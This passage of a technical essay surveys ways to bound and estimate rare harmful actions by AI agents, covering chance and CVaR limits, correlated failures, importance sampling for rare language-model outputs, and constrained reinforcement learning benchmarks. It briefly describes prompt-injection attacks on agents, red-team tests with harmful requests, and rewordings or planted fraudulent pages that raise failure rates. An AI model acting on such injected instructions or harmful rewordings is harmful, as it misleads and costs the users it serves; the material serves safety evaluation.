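| A deployment to 1,000 users, for one week | 1,000 | 25% |
| The same deployment, for a year | 52,000 | Almost 100% |

The agent would therefore meet a limit of 0.1% per action but exceed a limit of 0.1% per run. To keep the chance over 1,000 orders below 1%, the designer would need to reduce the probability per order to about 1 in 100,000, roughly one twenty-ninth of its current value. The same arithmetic applies to long tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that gets each necessary step right 99% of the time has less than an even chance of finishing 69 steps without an error.

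A user might want to limit their own losses, while a company might want to limit the total. An agent's software can most easily enforce a limit per action or per run. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives each run a single risk budget. Before each step, its program samples several possible results and scores how bad each would be. If a weighted average of the worst scores exceeds the remaining budget, the program rejects the step and tries another action. After several rejections, it ends the run with a safe reply.

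Pan and colleagues also tested replacing the tail measure with a plain average. Against attacks that slip malicious instructions into the agent's prompt, the full method let 45% succeed, averaged over four models. The plain average let 79% succeed, about as many as having no defence (77%). Part of this gap may be mechanical, since an average is never higher than the matching tail measure, so the same budget lets more steps through. Removing the shared budget weakened the defence even more.

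A limit on a whole run can also conflict with the same limit applied partway through. Suppose an agent visits one of two shops with equal chance. At one it loses $30, $10 or nothing, with equal chances, and at the other it always loses $20. The designer requires the average loss in the worst two-thirds of cases to be at most $20. Once the agent has reached either shop, this average is exactly $20, so it meets the limit. But before it sets out, the worst four of the six equally likely cases are losses of $30, $20, $20 and $20, which average $22.50, so the plan fails. Majumdar and Pavone recommend calculating the risk one step at a time, from the last step back to the first, which removes such conflicts. They admit that the result is harder to interpret than a limit on the total.

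### When failures come together

The formula for repeated actions holds only if failures are independent, and agents' failures often are not. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that one coding agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of the difference.

*Grounded Scaling* (2026) points out that a long run can be more likely to succeed than the formula predicts if failures cluster in the same runs. If every step has an independent 90% chance of success, a 20-step run succeeds 12% of the time. If the agent instead succeeds at every step in 90% of its runs and fails at every step in the rest, each step still succeeds 90% of the time, and so does the whole run.

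When failures cluster across a deployment, they become rarer but larger. Suppose 1,000 households each place one order, and consider only payments to the wrong seller. If the failures are independent, there is a 25% chance of at least one, and the average loss in the worst 1% of cases (the CVaR) is about $1,200. If all the agents fail together or not at all, the expected loss is the same, but the chance of any failure drops to 0.029% and each joint failure costs $500,000. The CVaR is then about $14,500. Under a chance constraint on "at least one failure", the second deployment would look hundreds of times safer, even though its CVaR is about twelve times higher.

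The second deployment is more realistic for some causes of failure, such as a fraudulent page that fools every copy of a model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites earlier theoretical work in which institutions that use the same model make perfectly correlated errors. Using several models helps less than one might hope. Research cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

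Nuclear engineers have long dealt with common-cause failures, in which two or more components fail because of a single shared cause, and the US nuclear regulator keeps records of them. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) adapts a standard engineering model of these failures, the beta-factor model, to language-model agents. In this model, a fixed share of each agent's failures comes from a cause that affects all of them. Suppose three agents vote on whether an order is correct, and each is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong in about 0.03% of cases. If a shared cause accounts for a tenth of each agent's errors, the figure rises to about 0.12%, and most of that comes from the shared cause, which adding more agents would not reduce.

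### How the formulations relate

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways researchers state a limit for a learning agent. The formulations differ in whether the limit covers the whole run or each step, and in how strictly it must hold.

| How firmly the limit holds | Whole run | Each step |
|---|---|---|
| On average | Expected total cost, or expected number of unsafe situations | Expected cost of the step |
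| With a set probability | Chance of ever reaching an unsafe situation | |
| With probability one | Total cost | Cost of the step, with a fixed or a changing limit |

Some of these limits can be rewritten as others. Counting unsafe situations is the same as adding up costs if each unsafe situation has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. A limit on the whole run becomes a limit on each step if the agent keeps track of its remaining budget. For example, if an agent may lose $30 per run and has already lost $25 by mistakenly buying six dozen eggs, its next action may lose at most $5. This conversion works both for limits on averages and for limits that hold with probability one. Wachi and colleagues therefore treat per-step limits that can change from step to step as the most general form in both families.

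The chance of ever reaching an unsafe situation is hard to control directly, so researchers often limit the expected number of unsafe situations, which is never smaller than that chance. Over 1,000 grocery orders, the expected number of payments to the wrong seller is 0.29 and the chance of at least one is 25%. A designer who accepts a 27% chance, and so limits the expected number to 0.27, would reject this policy unnecessarily but would never accept one whose chance exceeds 27%. The inequality holds regardless of how failures depend on each other, so it is safer to rely on than the formula for independent actions.

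CVaR, which is not among the seven, links the two families. The average of the worst 100% of cases is the expected cost, and the average approaches the worst case as the percentage shrinks. For the grocery agent, the average reaches $500 when the percentage falls to 0.029%. CVaR is never below the value at risk at the same level, so keeping the average of the worst 1% under $50 guarantees that the chance of losing more than $50 is at most 1%.

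Which percentage to use is an open question. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model whose CVaR level users can adjust after training, but gives no rule for choosing the level for a given application. Limits that hold with probability one require no such percentage, and *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) applies them to language models by tracking a remaining budget. Wachi and colleagues note that such limits usually make an agent safer but reduce the reward it earns.

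### Harms without a price and losses without a ceiling

Majumdar and Pavone require costs to be in money so that the deposit has a clear meaning. But money is a poor measure of some harms, such as those from a leaked medical record or from the ecstasy pills the Random Darknet Shopper bought for $48.

The measures require different amounts of information about how bad each outcome is. Expected cost and CVaR average different harms together, so the designer must decide how many wrong orders are as bad as one leaked record. Value at risk requires only a ranking of outcomes from mild to severe, and a chance constraint requires only a list of unacceptable ones. Separate chance constraints for each kind of harm are therefore easier to defend than a single average when the harms have no price.

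Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a severity scale instead. They score each violation of an agent's rules as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The agent's safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. They leave this score out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, averaging would hide rare catastrophes, but the safety score already averages over violations. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one that commits a severe violation in 1%. The scale also makes the worst violation only four times as bad as the mildest, whereas the losses in the grocery example differ by a factor of 250.

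A limit on probability alone is weakest when losses have no ceiling. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of losing $100 or more, a 0.5% chance of losing $200 or more, a 0.25% chance of losing $400 or more, and so on forever. It satisfies a chance constraint that allows a 1% chance of losing at least $100. But its expected loss is infinite, because losses between $100 and $200 add at least 50 cents, losses between $200 and $400 add at least another 50 cents, and each further doubling does the same. The average of the worst 1% is also infinite. Acerbi and Tasche's definition excludes such cases by requiring a finite average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes heavy-tailed severity as common among agents, meaning that most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic.

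The remedy is to cap the possible loss before choosing a probability. If losses follow this pattern smoothly, the average of the worst 1% is about $330 with a cap of $1,000 and about $790 with a cap of $100,000. A spending limit caps financial losses but may do little to limit other harms, as the Shopper's weekly budget showed.

### Whether any tolerated probability is too high

Any limit that allows a harm with some probability is open to the objection that it permits the harm. If a designer approves a 0.029% chance of paying the wrong seller on each order, and 1,000 households order weekly, the agent will make about 15 such payments a year on average. A critic would say that by calling this risk acceptable, the designer has given the agent permission to send 15 households' money to fraudsters.

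The usual objection to judging agents only by their worst case is that no useful action is free of risk. Majumdar and Pavone observe that a self-driving car whose goal was never to crash "would never leave the garage". Even if an agent orders the right eggs, the seller could go bankrupt or someone could steal the card details. Industries with strong safety records set failure targets above zero. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A worst-case rule also gives a careful agent and a careless one the same rating if both could conceivably cause the same disaster.

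The reply works for outcomes, but it does not justify every risky action. Buying eggs always carries some risk of fraud, but an agent can buy them without ever choosing an account the user did not name. If ruling out that choice has no downside, there is no reason to tolerate even a 0.029% chance of it. We also can't tell from the arithmetic whether the people exposed to the remaining risk have accepted it.

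The critic is also right that a limit can become a target. An agent that maximizes reward within a limit will take as much risk as the limit allows if more risk brings more reward. Suppose the agent mixes an action with a cost of 0 and a higher-reward action with a cost of 10. Raising the limit on average cost from 4 to 5 as a safety margin only makes the agent choose the second action 50% of the time instead of 40%.

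## Estimating how often a rare bad action occurs

All these limits depend on probabilities that a designer usually does not know. The grocery agent's 0.029% chance of paying the wrong seller came from a formula, which worked because the agent has only four actions with known scores. A real language-model agent can make the same payment through too many different texts for anyone to add up their probabilities, so the designer has to estimate the total by running the agent.

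### The 3/n rule

Suppose an agent places *n* independent test orders and never pays the wrong seller. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 in the formula is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. A thousand clean orders give an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, ten times the true rate in the grocery example. To claim at most one failure in a million, the designer needs about three million clean runs. If one run fails, the designer needs about 4.7 million runs in total. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula to policies trained by reinforcement learning and finds that about 45 clean episodes are enough for a limit of 5% at 90% confidence.

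Such a test is also hard to pass. An agent that fails on average once in a million runs has only a 5% chance of completing three million without a failure, so to pass usually, an agent must fail much less often than the claimed rate.

The tests that developers use for language models are far smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful requests. A clean result, meaning no harmful replies, puts the rate of such replies below 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that replies harmfully to one request in 10,000 would still get a clean result 95% of the time. Kaur defends such tests for more common harms, since 299 clean replies are enough to put a rate below 1%.

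These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, Kaur's correction reduces the 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 153 independent ones.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling avoids the need for millions of runs by making failures common and then correcting the estimate for that change. Suppose the grocery agent can pay the wrong seller either by garbling the account number, which happens in 0.020% of orders, or by picking a lookalike listing, which happens in 0.009%. The designer builds a second version of the agent, called the proposal, that garbles the number in 30% of orders and picks the lookalike in 15%.

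1. Run the proposal 1,000 times. On average, this gives 300 garbled numbers and 150 lookalikes.
2. Give each failure a weight, which is its probability under the real agent divided by its probability under the proposal. A garbled number gets 0.0002/0.30, or 0.000667, and a lookalike gets 0.00009/0.15, or 0.0006.
3. Add up the weights and divide by the number of runs. The weights come to 0.20 + 0.09 = 0.29, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.029%, the correct rate.

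The general formula for *N* runs is

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ Φ(*y*) × *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)

Here *y* is the text of one run, *p* and *q* are its probabilities under the real agent and the proposal, and Φ is 1 if the run is a failure and 0 otherwise. A language model computes the probability of each token as it writes, so the designer can multiply these probabilities to get *p* and *q* for any sampled text, without needing a list of the ways to fail.

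In the example, the estimate from 1,000 runs of the proposal is typically within about 3.5% of the true value. Reaching the same precision by running the real agent would take about 2.8 million orders.

### When the proposal misses a route

Suppose the designer's proposal instead garbles the account number in 45% of orders but picks the lookalike in only one order in 100,000. In 99 out of 100 tests of 1,000 runs, no lookalike appears. In those tests, the roughly 450 garbled numbers each have a weight of 0.000444, so the estimate is 0.020%, about a third too low. The designer would see no sign of the error in the results, because 450 failures with identical weights seem like very strong evidence.

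In the remaining test, a lookalike appears with a weight of 9, and the estimate is 0.92%, over 30 times too high. The average over all the tests is still correct, so statisticians call the method unbiased. But a designer who runs one test will almost certainly get the low figure. If the proposal never picks the lookalike, the average is also too low.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) measured an error of this kind in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They used two methods that learn a proposal to estimate how often a small story-writing model produces toxic text. Under the original definition of "toxic", both estimates were within 8% of a reference value from about a million plain samples. When they broadened the definition and reused the same samples, the true rate was 2.9 per 10,000, but the two methods gave 1.1 and 1.2 per 10,000. These estimates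 were about 60% too low because the proposals had concentrated on the most toxic stories.

The paper's own method uses the original model to generate many texts in parallel, without a separate proposal distribution. At intervals, it copies the texts that seem to be heading towards the event and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights so that the total probability stays the same. On the broadened definition, its estimates were off by between 1% and 14%. However, for another prompt with a true rate of 1.24 in 100,000, the best version's estimates had a standard deviation larger than their average, so a single run could be badly wrong.

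### Altering the model's weights

A good proposal must therefore make failures common without neglecting any likely route to them. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, a September study from Columbia University, build one by altering the weights of the language model itself, meaning the internal numbers that determine its output. (These are unrelated to the weights in importance sampling.)

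They start with a copy of the model and train it for 300 steps. At each step, the copy writes 128 texts, and the training program adjusts the copy to increase

*S* − λ*R*

*S* is a score that rises as the event becomes more likely. If the event is that a certain word appears, *S* is the average log-probability of that word over all positions in the text. *S* is useful even when the word never appears, so training can start without an example of the event. *R* measures how far the copy has moved from the original. At each position, it averages log(*q*/*p*) over all possible next tokens, weighted by the copy's probabilities *q*, then adds up these averages across positions.

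The penalty *R* is necessary because small differences in token probability multiply over the length of a text. If the original gives each of 50 tokens a probability 10% higher than the copy does, the text's importance weight is about 117 times what it would be if those probabilities were equal. The program raises λ when the importance weights in a batch become too uneven and lowers it when they are more even than necessary. After training, the researchers freeze the copy, draw new texts from it and apply the importance-sampling formula.

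Tests of the method covered 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion. The models were GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Google's Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion. Most events required a particular token to appear within the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Others required three tokens, or text that a simple classifier rated as profane.

Checking an estimate of one in a billion by plain sampling would take about 100 billion runs for a relative standard error of 10%. The model computes every token's probability at every position, so for single tokens, Yang and colleagues instead added up the target token's probabilities until its first appearance. This gives a precise reference value even if the token never appears.

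The table shows how many runs of GPT-2 Small each method needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value. The last column compares total compute, including training the copy.

| Event | Probability | Plain sampling | Altered model | Gain in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token within 50 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
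| "the", "was", "connect" in order within 10 | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| The same three words in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| "the", "was", "people" in order within 10 | 1 in 9,700 | 29,000 | 256 | 0.42 times |

The study's main result is an average gain of over 800 times for single tokens with probabilities below one in ten million. The method helps most with the rarest events because training takes a fixed amount of compute. In the last row of the table, the method used more than twice as much compute as plain sampling.

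With 128 runs per estimate after training, 95% of the estimates for the rarest GPT-2 events were within a factor of about 15 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the truth, averaged over events. A designer who wants to be reasonably sure of meeting a limit of one in a million would need an estimate below about one in 15 million. This is imprecise, but a plain test of 128 runs could only show that the rate was below about 2.3%.

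I am cautious about expecting similar gains for real agents. For single tokens within 10, Gemma-2, the larger model, needed 1,445 runs to reach the accuracy that GPT-2 Small reached with 349. An agent's run is also often thousands of tokens long, so the importance weights can diverge far more.

A single word is also unusually easy to search for, since the model outputs a probability for it at every position. It outputs no such probability for "the agent deleted important data". Yang and colleagues suggest scoring a necessary condition instead, such as issuing a delete command. That could work if every way of causing the harm involves the command. But if the agent could also destroy the data by overwriting it, training would favour deletion over overwriting, and the estimate would probably be too low.

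### Fixed inputs and random inputs

The Columbia study fixes the prompt and estimates how often the model's own sampling leads to the event. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) instead run the models at temperature 0 and randomize the input. They draw prompts token by token from a stated distribution and estimate how often the model's next token is a particular one. The models had only one, two or four layers, and the probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000.

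Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling over inputs with a method that fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolates into its tail. Importance sampling was more accurate, but it only works if the search finds inputs that cause the event. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function built to scramble its input. Finding an input that gives a particular output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the extrapolation method treats two parts of the activity as independent when they are only uncorrelated, which can bias the result.

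In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) fix the input, as the Columbia study does, but look at replies to harmful requests. They sent 313 such requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always took its most likely token, it replied harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 replies to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

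To estimate these rates with less computation, the researchers built an unsafe proposal by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, which made the model less likely to refuse. The proposal matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. This gain is much smaller than the Columbia figure, but the events are far less rare and much closer to the harms that worry developers. Another language model judged which replies were harmful, so its mistakes carry over into the estimates.

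### From test scale to deployment scale

A developer who tests a thousand queries may later serve millions, some of them riskier than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how risky the riskiest of these will be. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities, assuming that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

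For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its size. Two more tenfold increases in queries would bring it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should have a probability of about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or one in 60. The developer would have reason to worry about a deployment of that size even if the test produced no bad reply.

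Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. Across a wider range of settings, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, which suggests that some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

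Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful reply, because it is quick to compute. Angell and colleagues propose replacing that stand-in with their estimates. The approaches differ mainly in what they allow to vary.

| Work | Input | Model's sampling | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Random | Fixed (temperature 0) | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000 |
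| Jones and colleagues | Random | Random, reduced to one probability per query | Up to 1,000 test queries, forecasts for up to 90,000 |
| Angell and colleagues | Fixed | Random | Around 1 in 10,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | Fixed | Random | As rare as 1 in a billion |

### Failures nobody listed

All four approaches require defining the bad event first. If the designer of the grocery agent defines it only as a payment to the wrong seller, no amount of sampling will give an estimate of how often the agent publishes the user's address.

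*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next run will show a kind of failure that has not appeared before. The classic estimate of this chance, from Good and Turing, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. If 1,000 runs turned up five kinds of failure once each, the chance of a new kind on the next run is about 0.5%. The paper's bound stays valid however often the developer checks it. An ordinary 95% bound does not, because a developer who checks repeatedly and stops at the first good result has many chances to get that result by luck. On records of real coding-agent sessions, the paper's bound was tighter than those based on the classic estimate.

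Someone still has to recognize each failure and decide whether it is new. The method is also still subject to the 3/n rule, because *n* clean runs cannot bound the rate of new kinds of failure more tightly than the rate of all failures.

### Changing environments and hostile inputs

Importance sampling works even when the agent's world is random. If the real agent and the proposal act in the same world, the probabilities of the world's responses cancel in *p*/*q*, so the designer does not need to know them. But a proposal that pays the wrong seller in 45% of orders should not spend real money, so the designer has to run it in a simulated shop, and inaccuracies in the simulation will carry over to the estimate.

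The real shop may also change after the test. If one page in 1,000 is like the fraudulent page that the grocery agent has a 24% chance of falling for, the overall failure rate rises from 0.029% to about 0.053%, and a test on ordinary pages alone would miss almost half the risk.

Rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply, even when the new wording isn't meant to trick the model. Angell and colleagues had a second model write 25 such rewordings of each harmful request. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest rewording. The lower figure is uncertain because the check on it used only 10,000 plain samples per request, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

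An opponent can search for such a wording and then use it every time. Wu and Hilton give this as one reason to study rare failures, since an input that almost never occurs in training can become common once somebody benefits from sending it. An opponent only has to place the fraudulent page where the grocery agent will always find it to raise the failure rate to 24%, even though the estimate of 0.029% was correct for the pages in the test.

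## Constrained reinforcement learning

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer trains the agent to maximize reward while keeping its cost within a limit. The standard version limits only the average cost, so a trained agent can meet the limit and still occasionally incur a dangerously high cost.

### Turning a limit into a price

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It adds a cost for each step and a limit *d* to the ordinary Markov decision process. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, state the problem as

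maximize *J*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ *d*

Here *J*(π) is the expected total reward of a run under policy π, and *C*(π) is its expected total cost. Many methods count later steps for less, using a discount factor γ just below 1. If the world is small and the designer knows all its probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. For larger problems, most methods replace the limit with a price λ on cost, called a Lagrange multiplier:

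*L*(π, λ) = *J*(π) − λ(*C*(π) − *d*), with λ ≥ 0

To see why this works, imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then picks λ to minimize *L*. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and the adversary can make *L* arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy stays within the limit, the adversary can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves *L* equal to the reward. The policy with the highest *L* against this adversary is therefore the one with the highest reward within the limit.

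For any fixed λ, the term λ*d* is a constant, so the agent only has to maximize *J* − λ*C*. That is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step pays its reward minus λ times its cost. Training then alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(*C*(π) − *d*))

The penalty weight rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. The learning rate η sets the size of each adjustment.

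### A limit that calls for randomness

Suppose action A has a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, action B has a reward of 2 and no cost, and the average cost may be at most 1. An agent that takes A with probability *p* and B otherwise has an average cost of 4*p* and an average reward of 2 + 8*p*. The best policy within the limit takes A a quarter of the time, for an average reward of 4. A deterministic policy would have to take B every time, for a reward of 2. Kushwaha and colleagues link the need for randomness to having several limits at once, but a single limit is enough in this example.

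With a multiplier λ on cost, action A is worth 10 − 4λ and action B is worth 2. The two are equal when λ is 2, which is also the extra reward the agent gains per unit of additional cost allowed. For example, raising the cost limit from 1 to 1.1 lets the agent take A 27.5% of the time instead of 25%, which raises its average reward from 4 to 4.2.

The right multiplier λ does not by itself produce the right mixture of actions. At λ = 1.95 the agent always prefers A, and at λ = 2.05 it always prefers B. Suppose λ starts at 1.95 and η is 0.1. The agent takes A, exceeds the cost limit by 3, and λ rises to 2.25. The agent then takes B for three rounds, and λ falls by 0.1 each time, back to 1.95. The average cost over the four rounds meets the limit of 1, but no single version of the policy mixes the two actions. A designer who stops training when λ is 1.95 gets an agent that always takes A, at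 four times the permitted cost.

Policies built on neural networks change more gradually, but they also oscillate. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace violations during training to these oscillations. The standard update reacts late because it adds up past errors. They add one term that responds to how far the cost currently exceeds its limit and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them.

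### What an average limit permits

Even when training settles on the right mixture, every draw of A has a cost of 4. If a cost of 4 represents the accident the designer wanted to prevent, the best policy under the limit causes that accident in a quarter of all runs. The same limit would permit an action with a cost of 4 million, as long as the agent took it no more than once in 4 million runs.

The agent may reject a safer alternative. Suppose a third action, C, earns 3.5 and always costs exactly 1. An agent that always took C would never exceed the limit, but the mixture of A and B earns 4, so training favours the mixture. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) describes the general pattern as a mix of rare catastrophic behaviour and frequent, overly cautious behaviour.

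In *BCPPO* (2026), 18 of 175 trained policies met the average limit even though the average of their worst cases exceeded it. Most combinations of method and task did not show this pattern. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examined 38 archived training runs from four families of methods, on navigation tasks dense with hazards, and found substantial violations in the tail.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

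The first general method for training neural networks under such limits with a guarantee at every update was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), by Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. Instead of adjusting a price slowly, it calculates a new one at every step:

1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Estimate how small changes to the policy would affect both.
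3. Among policies close to the current one, choose the policy with the best predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the limit.
4. If no nearby policy is within the limit, move in the direction that lowers cost fastest and ignore reward.

The predictions are reliable only near the current policy, which is why the third step looks no further. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost can exceed the limit by at most

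√(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the permitted distance between the two policies, and ε is the largest average effect, across all situations, that one step under the new policy can have on expected future cost. The theorem shows why small steps are safer, but it guarantees very little at ordinary settings. With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the bound is 1,400 times ε, so even if ε is only 0.1, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140.

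The evidence for CPO therefore came mainly from experiments. Simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower zone, or for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit. A learned multiplier usually brought the cost to the limit eventually, but often overshot or undershot it first. With a four-legged robot, the cost under the learned multiplier spiked once the robot had learned to run, because the multiplier had been falling while the robot was too clumsy to break the limit.

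Fixed penalties did worst. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the same robot incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. The example with actions A and B is also sensitive to the size of the penalty, since penalties of 1.95 and 2.05 lead to opposite behaviour.

### Safety Gym

Two years later, a larger test, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), reversed the ranking. It is a set of simulated environments for measuring how well agents respect limits while they learn. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes its design and first results. Three robots (a point, a car and a four-legged "Doggo") each had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Each of the nine combinations of robot and task had two difficulty levels with hazards, making 18 environments. The program changed the layout for every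 run so that the robots could not memorize a safe path.

A robot received a cost of 1 for each step on which it did something unsafe, such as entering a hazard or hitting a fragile vase. Each run lasted 1,000 steps and the limit on the average total cost per run was 25, so robots could behave unsafely on an average of 2.5% of steps. Ray and colleagues trained each method three times per environment, with a different random seed each time. The table gives averages over the 18 environments relative to PPO, a common training method that does not use the costs.

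| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a learned multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO, a similar method that ignores costs | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO with a learned multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO removed only about 40% of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors in its predictions, though they also left out a learned failure predictor that the 2017 experiments had used. Learned multipliers removed almost all of the excess but lost at least two thirds of the reward. With Doggo, PPO with a multiplier earned no reward, so its low cost means little, since a robot that accomplishes nothing is unlikely to go near a hazard.

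### Newer benchmarks

The trade-off persists in newer work. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven constrained methods and plain PPO on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. It trained each method ten times per task and counted a method as safe if its average cost stayed below 25. A "win" in the table means the highest reward among the safe methods on one of the 24 combinations of task and level.

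| Method | How it handles cost | Safe | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Learned multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| PPOPID | Multiplier with the damping terms of Stooke and colleagues | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows after violations | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Small steps within a cost limit, like CPO | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and lowering cost | 58% | 3 |
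| PPOSauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 25% | 1 |

The plain learned multiplier was again the safest method and again earned little reward. Damping the multiplier raised reward slightly but made the method less safe. When the agents had to learn from camera images instead of direct measurements, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks, even without a limit.

Rankings like these are fragile. Tomilin and colleagues found that with three training runs, the number used in Safety Gym, the 95% confidence interval typically extended about 40% either side of the mean. On a box-pushing task, changing one general training setting raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of FOCOPS, which had previously scored higher. Small differences between methods therefore mean little, although the gap between CPO and the learned multipliers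 in Safety Gym is probably too large to be due to chance, even with only three seeds.

### Limits on the worst runs

A designer who cares about the tail can limit the average of the worst cases, or require every run to stay within the limit. For an agent that can choose only A or B, the results are:

| Limit | Share of A | Average reward | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 | 4 |
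| Average cost at most 1 | 25% | 4 | 4 |
| Average of the worst 10% at most 1 | 2.5% | 2.2 | 4 |
| Cost at most 1 in every run | 0% | 2 | 0 |

How much reward an agent gives up under a stricter limit depends on what other actions it can take. If action C is available, an agent under either of the two strictest limits always takes it and earns 3.5, only 0.5 less than under the average limit.

To train against the worst cases, the designer updates the multiplier λ using their average instead of the overall average. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) shows that this always pushes λ up at least as much as the overall average would. For example, when the agent takes A a quarter of the time, the overall average is exactly 1, which would leave λ unchanged, but the worst 10% average 4, so λ keeps rising. The drawback is that each update depends on few runs, and only one if the designer uses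 the worst 1% of a batch of 100.

The method of Moghimi and Ávila Pires uses more of the data by penalizing the part of a run's cost above the limit. They compared it with an otherwise similar agent under an average limit, on a task in which a simulated car drives to a series of goals. The agent under the average limit met it on average but often exceeded it in individual runs, sometimes by more than double. The agent trained with their method had almost no excess cost and earned only slightly less reward. Their method also earned far more reward than existing methods on all 16 navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, so a stricter limit need not make an agent perform worse if the training method is better.

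*BCPPO*, which also targets the tail, had more mixed results. In 13 of 30 comparisons with other methods, it had both a higher reward and a smaller tail. In the other 17, it did better on one of these measures but worse on the other.

### Putting the remaining budget into the state

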